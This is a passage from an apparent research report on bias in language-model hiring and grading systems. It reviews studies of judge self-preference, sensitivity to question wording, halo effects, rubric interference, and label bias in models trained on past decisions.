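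A study with newer models also found little benefit from listing criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them, without being told which model had written which answer. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. When the researchers removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, the average gap was 1.26 places. Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, so hiding the author is not much of a safeguard.

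This experiment is weaker evidence against narrow questions than it may appear, because the five criteria are broad and the instructions said that the ranking did not have to follow the scores. The 1.22 therefore measures self-preference in a broad judgement made alongside some sub-scores. The sub-scores themselves were mixed. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower and still ranked them 2.22 places higher. Raw scores mix self-preference with general strictness, because a strict judge also marks down its own answers. In a second test, on simulated patient consultations, Ansari and colleagues adjusted for how each judge used the scale and found that, on average, the models favoured themselves in their scores.

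### When applicants write with AI

Self-preference matters in hiring because most job seekers now use AI tools to prepare applications, and the employer's system may run on the same model as the applicant's. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 resumes that people had written before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every resume, based on the rest of its contents, and then chose between that summary and the human one. After adjusting for writing quality, most of the large models selected their own summaries at a rate 67 to 82 percentage points higher than the human ones, which means they chose their own about 83% to 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified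 applicants who wrote their own summaries.

Those figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary screening. The models compared two summaries directly, which is the format in which Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference. They also did not see the rest of the resume. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, came closer to normal practice. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models could also see the candidate's CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none.

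The choice of writing tool still affected some candidates. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small free model and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. An average of 1.8 stronger candidates lost their places because of this difference, in addition to about two who would have lost them even if everyone had used the same tool. AI wrote all the letters, so the experiment can't show how people who write their own would fare.

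Pagan and colleagues traced most of the models' preferences to measurable features of the letters, above all how closely the wording resembled the job advertisement. This makes it more plausible that the two products Privacy International tested preferred a ChatGPT-written CV because it borrowed the advertisement's language, rather than because it was written in a related model's style.

The studies of criterion-by-criterion scoring found self-preference when models graded AI answers. The two hiring studies found it in overall judgements of applications, but neither asked separate narrow questions. It is therefore an inference that self-preference also affects narrow questions about resumes. This seems likely for a question such as "Is the cover letter clearly written?" and much less likely for "Does the applicant hold a payroll qualification?", because the model would have to overlook or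 invent a fact to give a false yes.

If self-preference affects a sub-score, it can create a gap between groups that use AI writing tools at different rates. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women write with the employer's model, and that doing so adds 0.5 points to the communication score. Men would then gain an average of 0.1 points over women (0.2 × 0.5). A correspondence test that changes only the name would miss this gap. An auditor could find it by having several tools rewrite the same applications and comparing the sub-scores.

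The auditor should also check how much rewriting changes the scores in general. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had small open models score 102 invented candidates against a list of each job's requirements. They then presented the same facts differently, for example by polishing the prose with AI or scrambling the layout. This changed which of two candidates scored higher, or whether they tied, in roughly 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, changed its decision 30% of the time. Each model gave one overall score, so the experiment shows that a list of requirements in the prompt doesn't make a broad judgement stable. It didn't test whether asking a separate question about each requirement would.

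### The wording of the question

The phrasing of a criterion can affect the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether medical answers met criteria that doctors had written. The researchers then trained a second program to predict those verdicts from the criteria alone. After adjusting for some verdicts being more common than others, the program was right 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

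The judge may still have taken the answers into account. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, so anyone who knows the subject could predict many failures from the criteria alone. To test this, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write two answers to the same question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. In 493 such pairs, the judge passed the first and failed the second only 38% of the time. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of pairs and reversed the correct verdicts in 18%. A coin toss for each answer would get 25% of pairs right.

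They also reversed the criterion and left the answer alone, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 17% of the answers from one model and 32% of those from another. Most often the judge said no both times, finding that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite. The judge was more likely to say no to longer criteria and to those containing words such as "fail" and "not".

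These failure rates are probably much higher than those of a current commercial model. The judge was a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the test material, whose quality was only checked manually. Pombal and colleagues' judges answered 81% to 91% of the instruction criteria correctly. But an employer can run the same test on any system at little cost. The employer can ask whether an applicant has managed a team, then whether the applicant has never managed a team, and look for applicants who get the same answer to both.

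An employer who rewrites a biased question should run this test on the new version, because a question that the model always answers "no" would measure nothing and still show no gap between groups.

### Which questions showed more bias?

The evidence suggests that bias is greater on questions that call for an impression of the person. Wen and colleagues found larger gaps for cultural fit than for skills in all five models they tested, and Rao and colleagues found larger gaps in whether candidates seemed employable than in whether they promoted themselves. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical conversations, where model judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, and relatively little on following instructions. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria that described a fault than on those that described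 a merit.

However, these findings concern different things. The first is a response to changed names and activities, the second is an unexplained difference between two groups of real people, and the third is a preference for a model's own writing. The medical criteria also had no checkable answers, so the researchers had to treat the majority verdict of five models as correct. There are also exceptions. Storytelling was a single, specific question but showed a large gap, and the coding tests had completely objective answers but the highest ratios of self-preference.

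Bias therefore seems to depend less on how narrow a question is than on what the model must do to answer it. Finding a stated fact leaves little room for bias, while judging style or working out a difficult answer leaves more. This is a reasonable hypothesis for an employer to act on, but none of these experiments tested it directly, because they compared questions about different properties. A direct test would measure the same property in two ways. For example, a model could rate each applicant's "leadership" from 0 to 10 and, in a separate request, state how many people the applicant has managed and for how long. If changing the name on the resume changed the rating but not the counts, the difference would be due to the form of the question.

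## Does the answer to one question leak into the others?

An auditor can trace a gap to a particular question only if each sub-score measures its own property. If a model's overall impression of an applicant affects all its answers, a bias with one cause produces a gap on every question, and the auditor may fix the wrong question.

Suppose two systems ask the same four questions, and an auditor tests both with male and female versions of the same applications. In system A, a woman's name lowers only the communication score, by 1 point. In system B, it lowers the model's overall impression, which takes 0.5 points off every score:

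| Question | Weight | Gap in A | Contribution in A | Gap in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Communication | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Culture fit | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.20** | | **0.50** |

The arithmetic is correct for both systems, but the employer can use it to find the cause only in system A, where rewriting the communication question removes the whole gap. In system B, skills contributes the most only because it has the largest weight, and rewriting that question would not stop the model from reacting to the name. Dropping it would not help either. Every question has the same gap, so the total gap stays at 0.50 whichever questions the employer keeps and however it weights them.

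### Halo in human ratings

Psychologists have known about this problem in human ratings for over a century. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of soldiers and found that the scores for different qualities were too closely related. For three of the raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. He concluded that raters tended "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let this feeling influence their judgement of each quality, an effect he named halo.

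Correlated scores alone don't prove halo, because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. Someone who has run a payroll department for ten years probably knows the software and the tax rules and can manage a team. A model that gives her a 9 for all three may be right. This distinction dates back at least to Bingham's article *Halo, Invalid and Valid* (1939).

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles from the 1970s and found four measures of halo. Some researchers looked at the correlations between ratings, and others at how little the ratings given to one person varied. Real similarity between a person's abilities could produce either result. Another method comes closer to isolating halo, because it tests whether a rater scores particular people higher or lower overall than other raters do.

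Saal and colleagues also describe two forms of halo that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson distinguished in 1977. In the weaker form, an overall impression fills in missing or ambiguous information. In the stronger form, it changes a judgement even when the rater has enough information to judge independently. Only an experiment can demonstrate the stronger form.

Resumes leave a lot out, so the weaker form is probably common in hiring. If Nadia Brandt's resume did not mention tax rules, a model might estimate her knowledge of them from her experience with payroll software. That could be a sensible guess, but the auditor would then have two scores based on one piece of evidence, and any bias in the first would also affect the second.

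### Measuring halo in language models

The same problem arises in essay grading. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) compared models' scores with human scores for separate aspects of language learners' writing. When they asked a model for only an overall score, that score correlated strongly with the human scores for each aspect, sometimes more strongly than the model's own score for that aspect did. An employer that checks a model's communication scores against a recruiter's could therefore find good agreement even if the model's scores only repeat an overall impression of the candidate.

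Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real similarity. Twelve models graded 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. They scored each Portuguese essay on the five competencies of Brazil's national secondary school exam, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. A statistical model then predicted every score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the competency. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves a residual:

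residual = actual score − predicted score.

A grader's residual on a competency is its score minus the predicted score. Residual halo is the average correlation between a grader's residuals on different competencies, after putting them on a common scale. Suppose the prediction for an essay is 120 on every competency. A grader that gives it 160 for language and 120 for everything else has one positive residual, while a grader that gives it 160 for everything has five. If the second grader also scores other essays below the prediction on every competency, its residuals rise and fall together and its residual halo is high. An essay that is good on every competency doesn't raise residual halo, because the prediction already takes its quality into account.

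The average residual halo across the twelve models was 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest, 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, 0.49. Even this measure doesn't prove that a grader is wrong, because a grader that noticed a real strength the others had missed would also raise all five scores together.

Sunkavalli had planned to compare the models with trained human graders. The first comparison suggested that the models had more halo, since the humans averaged 0.148. But the humans had graded the English essays, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had eleven of the models score two sets of those English essays on the same traits as the humans, and calculated residual halo for everyone together:

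| English essays | Models | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result, and no model had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. However, the humans' halo figures had risen from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because the predictions now depended mostly on the models' scores, so a human who disagreed with the models about an essay's quality appeared to have more halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and an employer can't conclude from this study whether models have more or less halo than recruiters.

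A smaller experiment is more useful to an employer deciding how to design a system. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Because the essays and the models were the same, real similarity between the competencies can't explain the fall. Random variation could still explain part of it, because a random difference within one request can move all five scores together, while random differences between five requests are unrelated and weaken the correlations. Sunkavalli added the experiment after the planned analyses and describes it as exploratory.

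### Rubric interference

Halo makes scores more alike, but other questions asked alongside it can also change an answer in no consistent direction. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent call this rubric interference and measured it in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). In one of their examples, a model grading a short answer about business ethics gave 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged each criterion alone. When it judged three criteria together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support.

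The researchers ran four tests, keeping the graded answer the same. They expanded the list of criteria from one to all of them, compared short lists with longer ones that included the same criteria, shuffled the order, and added criteria from unrelated conversations as noise.

HealthBench, one of the three datasets, contains medical conversations with yes/no criteria. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, gave the same verdict on every criterion in separate and joint scoring for only 36% of conversations. Individual verdicts matched far more often, at 89%. The figure for whole conversations is lower because each has up to ten criteria, and one changed verdict makes the whole conversation count as inconsistent. The test set had only about 50 conversations, so the 36% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

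Chance doesn't explain the changes, since all the models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation with different random seeds. But the other tests suggest that the additional criteria were not the only cause. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B's verdict on a criterion stayed the same:

| Change to the list | HealthBench (yes/no) | ResearchQA (0 to 4) | FLASK (1 to 5) |
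|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to all | 88.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Shuffled order | 90.0% | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% | 72.6% | 69.4% |

Shuffling the criteria changed almost as many verdicts as going from one criterion to the full list. Much of the interference may therefore be general sensitivity to prompt changes. In hiring, changes unrelated to group membership would average out across applicants, but an individual could still lose an interview because of them.

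The order of the questions can matter because a model can draw on its earlier answers when it writes later ones. The researchers measured how much attention a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, gave to each part of the text in ten samples. While writing about the second criterion, it gave 17% of its attention to what it had written about the first.

They then retrained the models to resist interference. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model evaluated one criterion at a time, and the model learned to reason more like the copy when scoring jointly. For Qwen3-32B, the share of fully identical results rose from 25% to 42% on ResearchQA, which contains answers to scientific questions, and from 41% to 59% on FLASK, which covers general instructions. On HealthBench it stayed at 36%. The method worked less well when a model reasoned at length before answering. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B improved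 from 23% to 52% without lengthy reasoning, but only from 22% to 29% with it.

Retraining requires access to the model's internal weights, so it isn't an option for most employers that buy a commercial system. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. Before retraining, the two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference model, more often when they judged the HealthBench criteria together (77% and 73%) than separately (73% and 70%). The two larger models agreed with it slightly more often when they judged the criteria separately. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes provide useful context.

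### Separate and joint scoring in newer models

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two arrangements using newer commercial models, which gave verdicts on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. They also repeated some of the joint requests to find out how many verdicts would change anyway:

| Model | Verdicts that differ between separate and joint scoring | Verdicts that change when the joint request is repeated |
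|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

More than half of the differences between separate and joint scoring would probably have occurred without any change of format. On the texts with repeated requests, about a tenth of the total, changing the format produced 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points more disagreement than repeating the request did, and all three increases were statistically significant. An auditor who compares the formats without repeating requests would therefore overestimate how much the questions affect each other.

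The format made little difference to accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons with human labels, and only two differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Both favoured joint scoring. On essays by English learners, Luna and Gemini matched the human label about six percentage points more often when they judged all the criteria at once.

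This is evidence that separate questions don't make a system more accurate. It doesn't show which format makes bias easier to trace. A model could make the same number of errors in both formats, but if joint scoring spreads one error across several sub-scores, an auditor will have more trouble finding its source.

### What each remedy leaves unsolved

Asking each question in a separate request prevents the model from reading one answer while it writes the next. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judging criteria one at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, partly because the model has to write an answer for each criterion either way.

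But a model that receives the whole resume with every question can form the same impression each time. This may be why about half of the halo remained in Sunkavalli's experiment. In system B, if all four separate requests included a woman's name, the model could take 0.5 points off her score in each one, and the auditor would see the same table as before. Separate requests also don't reduce every bias, since Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when models judged one criterion at a time.

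An irrelevant detail can affect a language model's judgement. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had a language model classify business models and added a sentence naming someone who backed one of them. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk instead of an unknown person shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points. A famous employer or university on a resume might similarly affect the answer to a question about writing.

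An employer that keeps all the questions in one request can shuffle them for each applicant, so that the skills question doesn't always follow the culture fit question and the effects of position average out across applicants. Saal and colleagues cite a related 1949 finding about human raters, whose ratings of two traits correlated more when the traits were closer together on the form. Even with shuffling, each applicant's scores can still depend on the random order she gets, and an impression formed from the resume affects her scores in any order. Averaging scores from several orders would reduce the element of luck, but the extra requests would undo much of the efficiency gained by scoring the questions together.

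Shorter descriptions may help too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models generally scored separate traits better with a few keywords per trait than with long guidelines. For a single overall score, the long guidelines often worked better. This may be because detailed descriptions of several traits give the model too many requirements to apply at once.

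The remaining option is to show the model only the part of the application that each question needs. For the question about managing a team, it would receive Nadia's job titles, dates and duties, but not her name, university or hobbies. For the question about clear writing, it would receive her cover letter without the name and address. Her name could then not affect either answer. Wang and colleagues made a similar, untested suggestion for human assessors.

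The selected passages can still contain proxies. Job duties may include "maternity cover" or volunteering for a women's network, and wording may differ between groups. Gaebler and colleagues' models still inferred race and gender from applications without names. Shorter passages should contain fewer such clues, but an auditor would have to test whether they contain few enough to prevent this.

If a language model selects the passages, it reads the whole resume and might select weaker evidence for some groups than for others. It might also miss the team that Nadia managed as a volunteer because she listed it under hobbies. Her score for team management would then be too low, even though the model that scored it made no mistake. An auditor therefore needs a record of the passages used to answer each question, as well as the answer. A correspondence test should change the name before the selection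 step, since otherwise it would miss any bias in the selection.

### What a hiring experiment would have to measure

These experiments on halo and interference used essays, AI answers and other texts, but no job applications. The essays Sunkavalli used also had no demographic information about their writers, so they can't show whether halo spreads bias against a group from one score to another.

A hiring experiment could start with resumes like those in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, which combine qualifications independently of each other. People who know payroll software would then be no more likely than others to have managed a team, and a correlation between those two sub-scores could not come from a real relationship among the applicants. The researchers would change one thing at a time and record every sub-score. The results might look like this invented example:

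| Change to the resume | Software | Tax rules | Team management | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove payroll software | −5.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Remove team management | −0.7 | −0.2 | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| Replace a man's name with a woman's | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Removing payroll software should lower the software score. The 1.5-point fall in the tax score could be a reasonable guess if the resume doesn't mention tax. If the resume lists a tax qualification, the model has the information it needs, so the fall is evidence of the stronger form of halo. The fall in the writing score can't be explained as a reasonable guess if the researchers kept the writing equally clear. In the last row, the name affects every score equally, as in system B.

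The researchers would also have to decide which attributes are relevant to each question, as Castleman and colleagues did for each job. For example, knowing payroll software is relevant to the job but not to how clearly someone writes.

They would then score the same resumes in four ways: all questions together in a fixed order, all together in shuffled orders, separately with the whole resume, and separately with only the relevant passages. If the name affected the scores on every question in joint scoring but on only one in separate scoring, separate requests would make the bias easier to locate. If the effect stayed the same until the model received only the relevant passages, signals in the rest of the resume would be responsible.

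Each arrangement would also need repeated identical requests, to measure how much the scores change by chance, and questions with known answers, to measure accuracy. As Chen and Xiao point out, a changed decision can correct an error as well as introduce one. Cost should not be an obstacle, since Sunkavalli's 110,571 requests cost about $460.

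## Does a model built on narrow criteria inherit less bias from past decisions?

An employer can set the weights in a combination rule by hand, or it can train a model to find the weights that best reproduce its past hiring decisions. If those decisions unfairly favoured men, the model will tend to favour men too. Label bias is unfairness in the past decisions or ratings (the "labels") on which a model is trained. It can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Isley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts patients' healthcare spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the model underrates Black patients' needs.

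The best-known case in hiring is a system that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the system based on anonymous accounts from people familiar with the project. Its developers trained it on ten years of resumes, most of them from men, and by 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured".

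Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but they could still have sorted candidates unfairly in some other way. The system also recommended unqualified people almost at random. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

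The Amazon team built 500 models and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past resumes, so dividing a resume into small pieces doesn't by itself prevent label bias. In a list of criteria, somebody chose each item because it matters for the job, and nobody would have chosen the word "women's".

### An experiment with a known bias

The bias a model inherits from real decisions is hard to measure because nobody knows how biased those decisions were. Isley and colleagues therefore added the bias themselves. They started with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy for 2025–2026. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct. They then made a biased copy by raising each man's score by an average of b points and lowering each woman's by the same amount, which shifted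 the average gap by 2b points in men's favour. They varied b from 0 to 2.5.

They trained some models to predict the biased scores from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. No single number has a stated meaning. The embeddings of an applicant's resume, transcripts, recommendation letters and essays totaled about 1,000 numbers.

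Other models used the scores that GPT-5 models gave every applicant on the 396 criteria. Of these criteria, 335 came from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from resumes. The researchers gave neither kind of model the applicant's gender. They then had each model score applicants it had not been trained on, and counted the top 20% as admitted.

### How the bias gets into the model

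A model trained on the biased scores can predict them better if it can infer which applicants are men. Suppose an application's embedding implies a 95% chance that the applicant is male. The best prediction then adds 0.95b for the likely male bonus and subtracts 0.05b for the possible female penalty, a net increase of 0.9b. In general, if p is the estimated probability that the applicant is male, the model adds (2p − 1)b to its prediction of the correct score.

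A correspondence test changes the gender signals in an application and so changes p. Isley and colleagues prove that the bias it measures is

bias = baseline bias + 2b × E[p(T(X, m)) − p(T(X, f))].

As before, T(X, m) and T(X, f) are the male and female versions of an application, and E is the average over applications. The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the correct scores. The last term measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender. It would be 0 if the model gave both versions the same probability of being male, and 1 if it predicted the correct gender with probability 1 each time.

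For the embeddings, this term was 0.912. The baseline was −0.67, meaning that the model gave female versions higher scores even without any added bias. With b at 2.5,

bias = −0.67 + 2 × 2.5 × 0.912 ≈ 3.9 points.

The male version of an application would therefore score almost 4 points higher than the female version, on a scale where most applicants are within 7 points of each other. The measured bias matched this prediction almost exactly. A weaker embedding model, with a gender term of 0.67, would add about 3.4 points of bias instead of 4.6.

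The formula also implies that a correspondence test could mislead an auditor. At b = 0.37, the added bias cancels the baseline, so the test detects no gender difference even though the training scores favour men by an extra 0.73 points.

Isley and colleagues also directly measured how well a model could predict gender from the embeddings. The model's AUC, or the probability that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, was 99.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

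### Which method admitted the best class?

The study compared the criteria with several other ways to reduce the bias. Redaction removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender before the embeddings were calculated. Averaging over genders scored a male and a female version of every application and took a weighted average of the two scores. Another model used the embeddings and the criteria together.

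| Inputs to the model | Bias in a correspondence test | Women in the admitted class | Quality of the admitted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Rises to about 3.9 points | Falls to almost none at b = 2.5 | Falls as b rises |
| Redacted embeddings | Zero by design | Fewer than with criteria | Lower than with criteria |
| Embeddings, averaged over genders | Zero by design | Substantially fewer than with criteria | Lower than with criteria, but generally better than redaction or using everything |
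| Embeddings and criteria | Rises with b | Fewer than with criteria | Lower than with criteria |
| Criteria alone | Close to zero | Stable, with the best gender balance | Highest |

Quality here means the average of the correct scores. The embedding model lowered this average by admitting less qualified men in place of more qualified women. Classes chosen with the criteria also scored higher on other measures, including grades and admissions tests.

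### Why the other remedies did worse

Redaction left enough clues for a model to predict gender from the redacted embeddings with an AUC of 81.2%. The correspondence test can't detect these clues, because the two versions of an application become identical once the explicit signs of gender are removed.

An invented example shows how bias survives. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women mention a certain sport. Anyone who mentions it is 80% likely to be a man, so a model trained with b = 2.5 adds 1.5 points for the sport and subtracts 1.5 points for its absence. Men gain an average of 0.9 points and women lose 0.9, a gap of 1.8 points, yet changing the name on an application would not affect its score.

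Such clues are common in application documents, as Gaebler and colleagues found with teaching applications. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender was easy to infer from German resumes written by language models, even after researchers had anonymised them and neutralised gendered words. The main clues were a small set of preferred words, including neutral ones such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker), so an employer could not find them by looking for stereotypes.

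The signal in human writing can be weaker. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers replaced the names and pronouns in letters for a medical training programme with female ones. Models then identified the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time. Removing the most revealing words lowered this only to 60%.

Averaging over genders failed for a different reason. The embeddings probably missed some relevant qualifications on which women did better, so a model trained on the correct scores used gender as a substitute for them. That would explain the baseline of −0.67, which disappeared when the researchers added the criteria. Averaging removes the women's advantage without restoring the missing information. With equal weights, it would lower the average woman's score by about a third of a point and raise the average man's by the same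 amount, even though the women's higher scores reflected real qualifications.

The model that used all the inputs did worse than the one that used only the criteria, because the embeddings let it infer gender again. The extra information improved its predictions of the biased scores but worsened its predictions of the correct ones. An employer can test a model only against its own past decisions, so the more biased model would look more accurate.

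Isley and colleagues also considered transforming the embeddings until they contain no information about gender, but rejected this remedy without testing it. Every decision based on the transformed embeddings would admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants, which would penalise the women if they were better qualified on average.

### Conditions that favoured the criteria

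The experiment is the closest direct test of whether narrow criteria reduce label bias, and its main result is robust to the choice of statistical method. The result also held when the researchers favoured White applicants instead of men, although they did not run a correspondence test for race. But several features of the design made it easier to reduce bias with narrow criteria than it would be for most employers.

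The "correct" scores came from a structured review in which officers used a guide that divided the score into categories and described what earned each number of points. The researchers built their criteria from that guide. When an early model's predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgements, the researchers asked what the criteria had missed and added it. The criteria therefore contained nearly everything that determined the correct score. An employer with no such guide would probably leave more out of its list.

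Isley and colleagues tested how much an incomplete list of criteria matters by training models on random subsets of the 811 inputs in the criteria model (the 396 criteria, other application data and markers for missing information). Measured bias stayed near zero even with only a tenth of the inputs, but the quality of the admitted class fell as they removed more inputs.

They also replaced the officers' scores with an outcome the officers had not judged, the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024. After they inflated the men's grades and deflated the women's, the criteria model still selected students with better real grades than the embedding model did. This makes it less likely that the result depends entirely on the match between the criteria and the scoring guide. However, this test covers only people who were admitted and enrolled.

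The criteria model's near-zero bias partly reflects how the researchers measured it. They changed gender signals in the essays, letters and resumes but not in the transcripts, which contained no names or gendered words in the versions they used. As a result, scores on 335 of the 396 criteria could not change. Most scores on the other 61 barely differed between the male and female versions, but some shifted detectably. The researchers used only one language model for the scoring, and another model's scores might vary more with gender.

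The most important limitation is that the added bias depended only on gender. Real assessors can also undervalue things that women do more often, such as part-time work. Even a bias that depends only on gender can distort the weights of legitimate criteria. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have worked in public service, in equal-sized groups, and past scores are 1 point too high for every man and 1 point too low for every woman:

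| Applicants | Share who are women | Average error in past scores |
|---|---|---|
| With public service | 60% | −0.2 |
| Without public service | 40% | +0.2 |

A model that uses only this criterion would undervalue public service by 0.4 points, giving it 0.1 points if it is really worth 0.5. Men and women with public service would both lose points, but women would lose more on average because more of them have it. A correspondence test would not detect this difference.

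Isley and colleagues tested a stronger version of this problem. They raised the past scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, subjects with more men, and lowered everyone else's. The criteria model still showed almost no bias in the correspondence test and admitted more women than the embedding model. But the quality of the class it admitted declined as the score advantage grew, and eventually fell below the embedding model's. The applicant's subject was one of the criteria, so the model could learn the unjustified preference directly. The researchers had also exempted these three subjects from the usual limit on weight size, which made the preference easier to learn.

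An employer can set the weights by hand to avoid learning distorted ones from past decisions. The weights then depend on the employer's own judgement of what the job requires, which may also be biased, but they are not fitted to the errors in those decisions.

### Hidden information in named features

The criteria model resembles a concept bottleneck model, a design that researchers first developed mainly for images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that predict named features, called concepts, and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. One model examined knee X-rays for ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and used them to grade arthritis. If a radiologist saw that a supposed bone spur was only a flaw in the image, she could correct that feature and the grade would change. The grades were about as accurate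 as those of an ordinary model. On photographs of birds, the bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of species, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary model.

A feature's score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, so this design doesn't guarantee that only the named features affect the result. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second model used those two numbers to decide whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and the second model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

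This is because the probabilities also reflected how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 1 does, so a slightly higher probability of a 4 can help to identify a 9. The first model did not need any information about the odd/even task for this to happen. Adding more features also lets more information through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough features could capture much of the content of the images, even if the features had no real meaning.

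In hiring, a model might score Nadia Brandt's team management at 3.2 and an equally experienced man's at 3.4 because of how their resumes are worded. That difference is too small to matter to a recruiter. But if similar differences run through hundreds of sub-scores, a model trained on biased decisions can combine them to infer gender. Rounding the scores or asking only yes/no questions removes some of the hidden information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no features could capture more about the digit images than one might expect.

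Removing biased criteria from a model can fail to remove its bias because the remaining criteria may carry the same information. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise people's activities in photographs. They measured how much more the models' answers revealed about a person's gender than those of an equally accurate model with random errors. The excess was 8.68% for an ordinary model and 8.19% for a bottleneck model, which bases its answers on a set of named concepts, even though most of those concepts were everyday objects or places. The researchers then removed the 46 concepts that a language model had rated as most gendered and retrained the bottleneck model, but its bias did not improve. They think the new weights carried gender through other concepts. Removing concepts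 without retraining reduced the bias by at most half a percentage point.

An employer that drops a biased question should therefore keep the remaining weights in the same proportions, or check the gap again if it retrains the model. Retraining may shift weight to other questions that reproduce the same past decisions.

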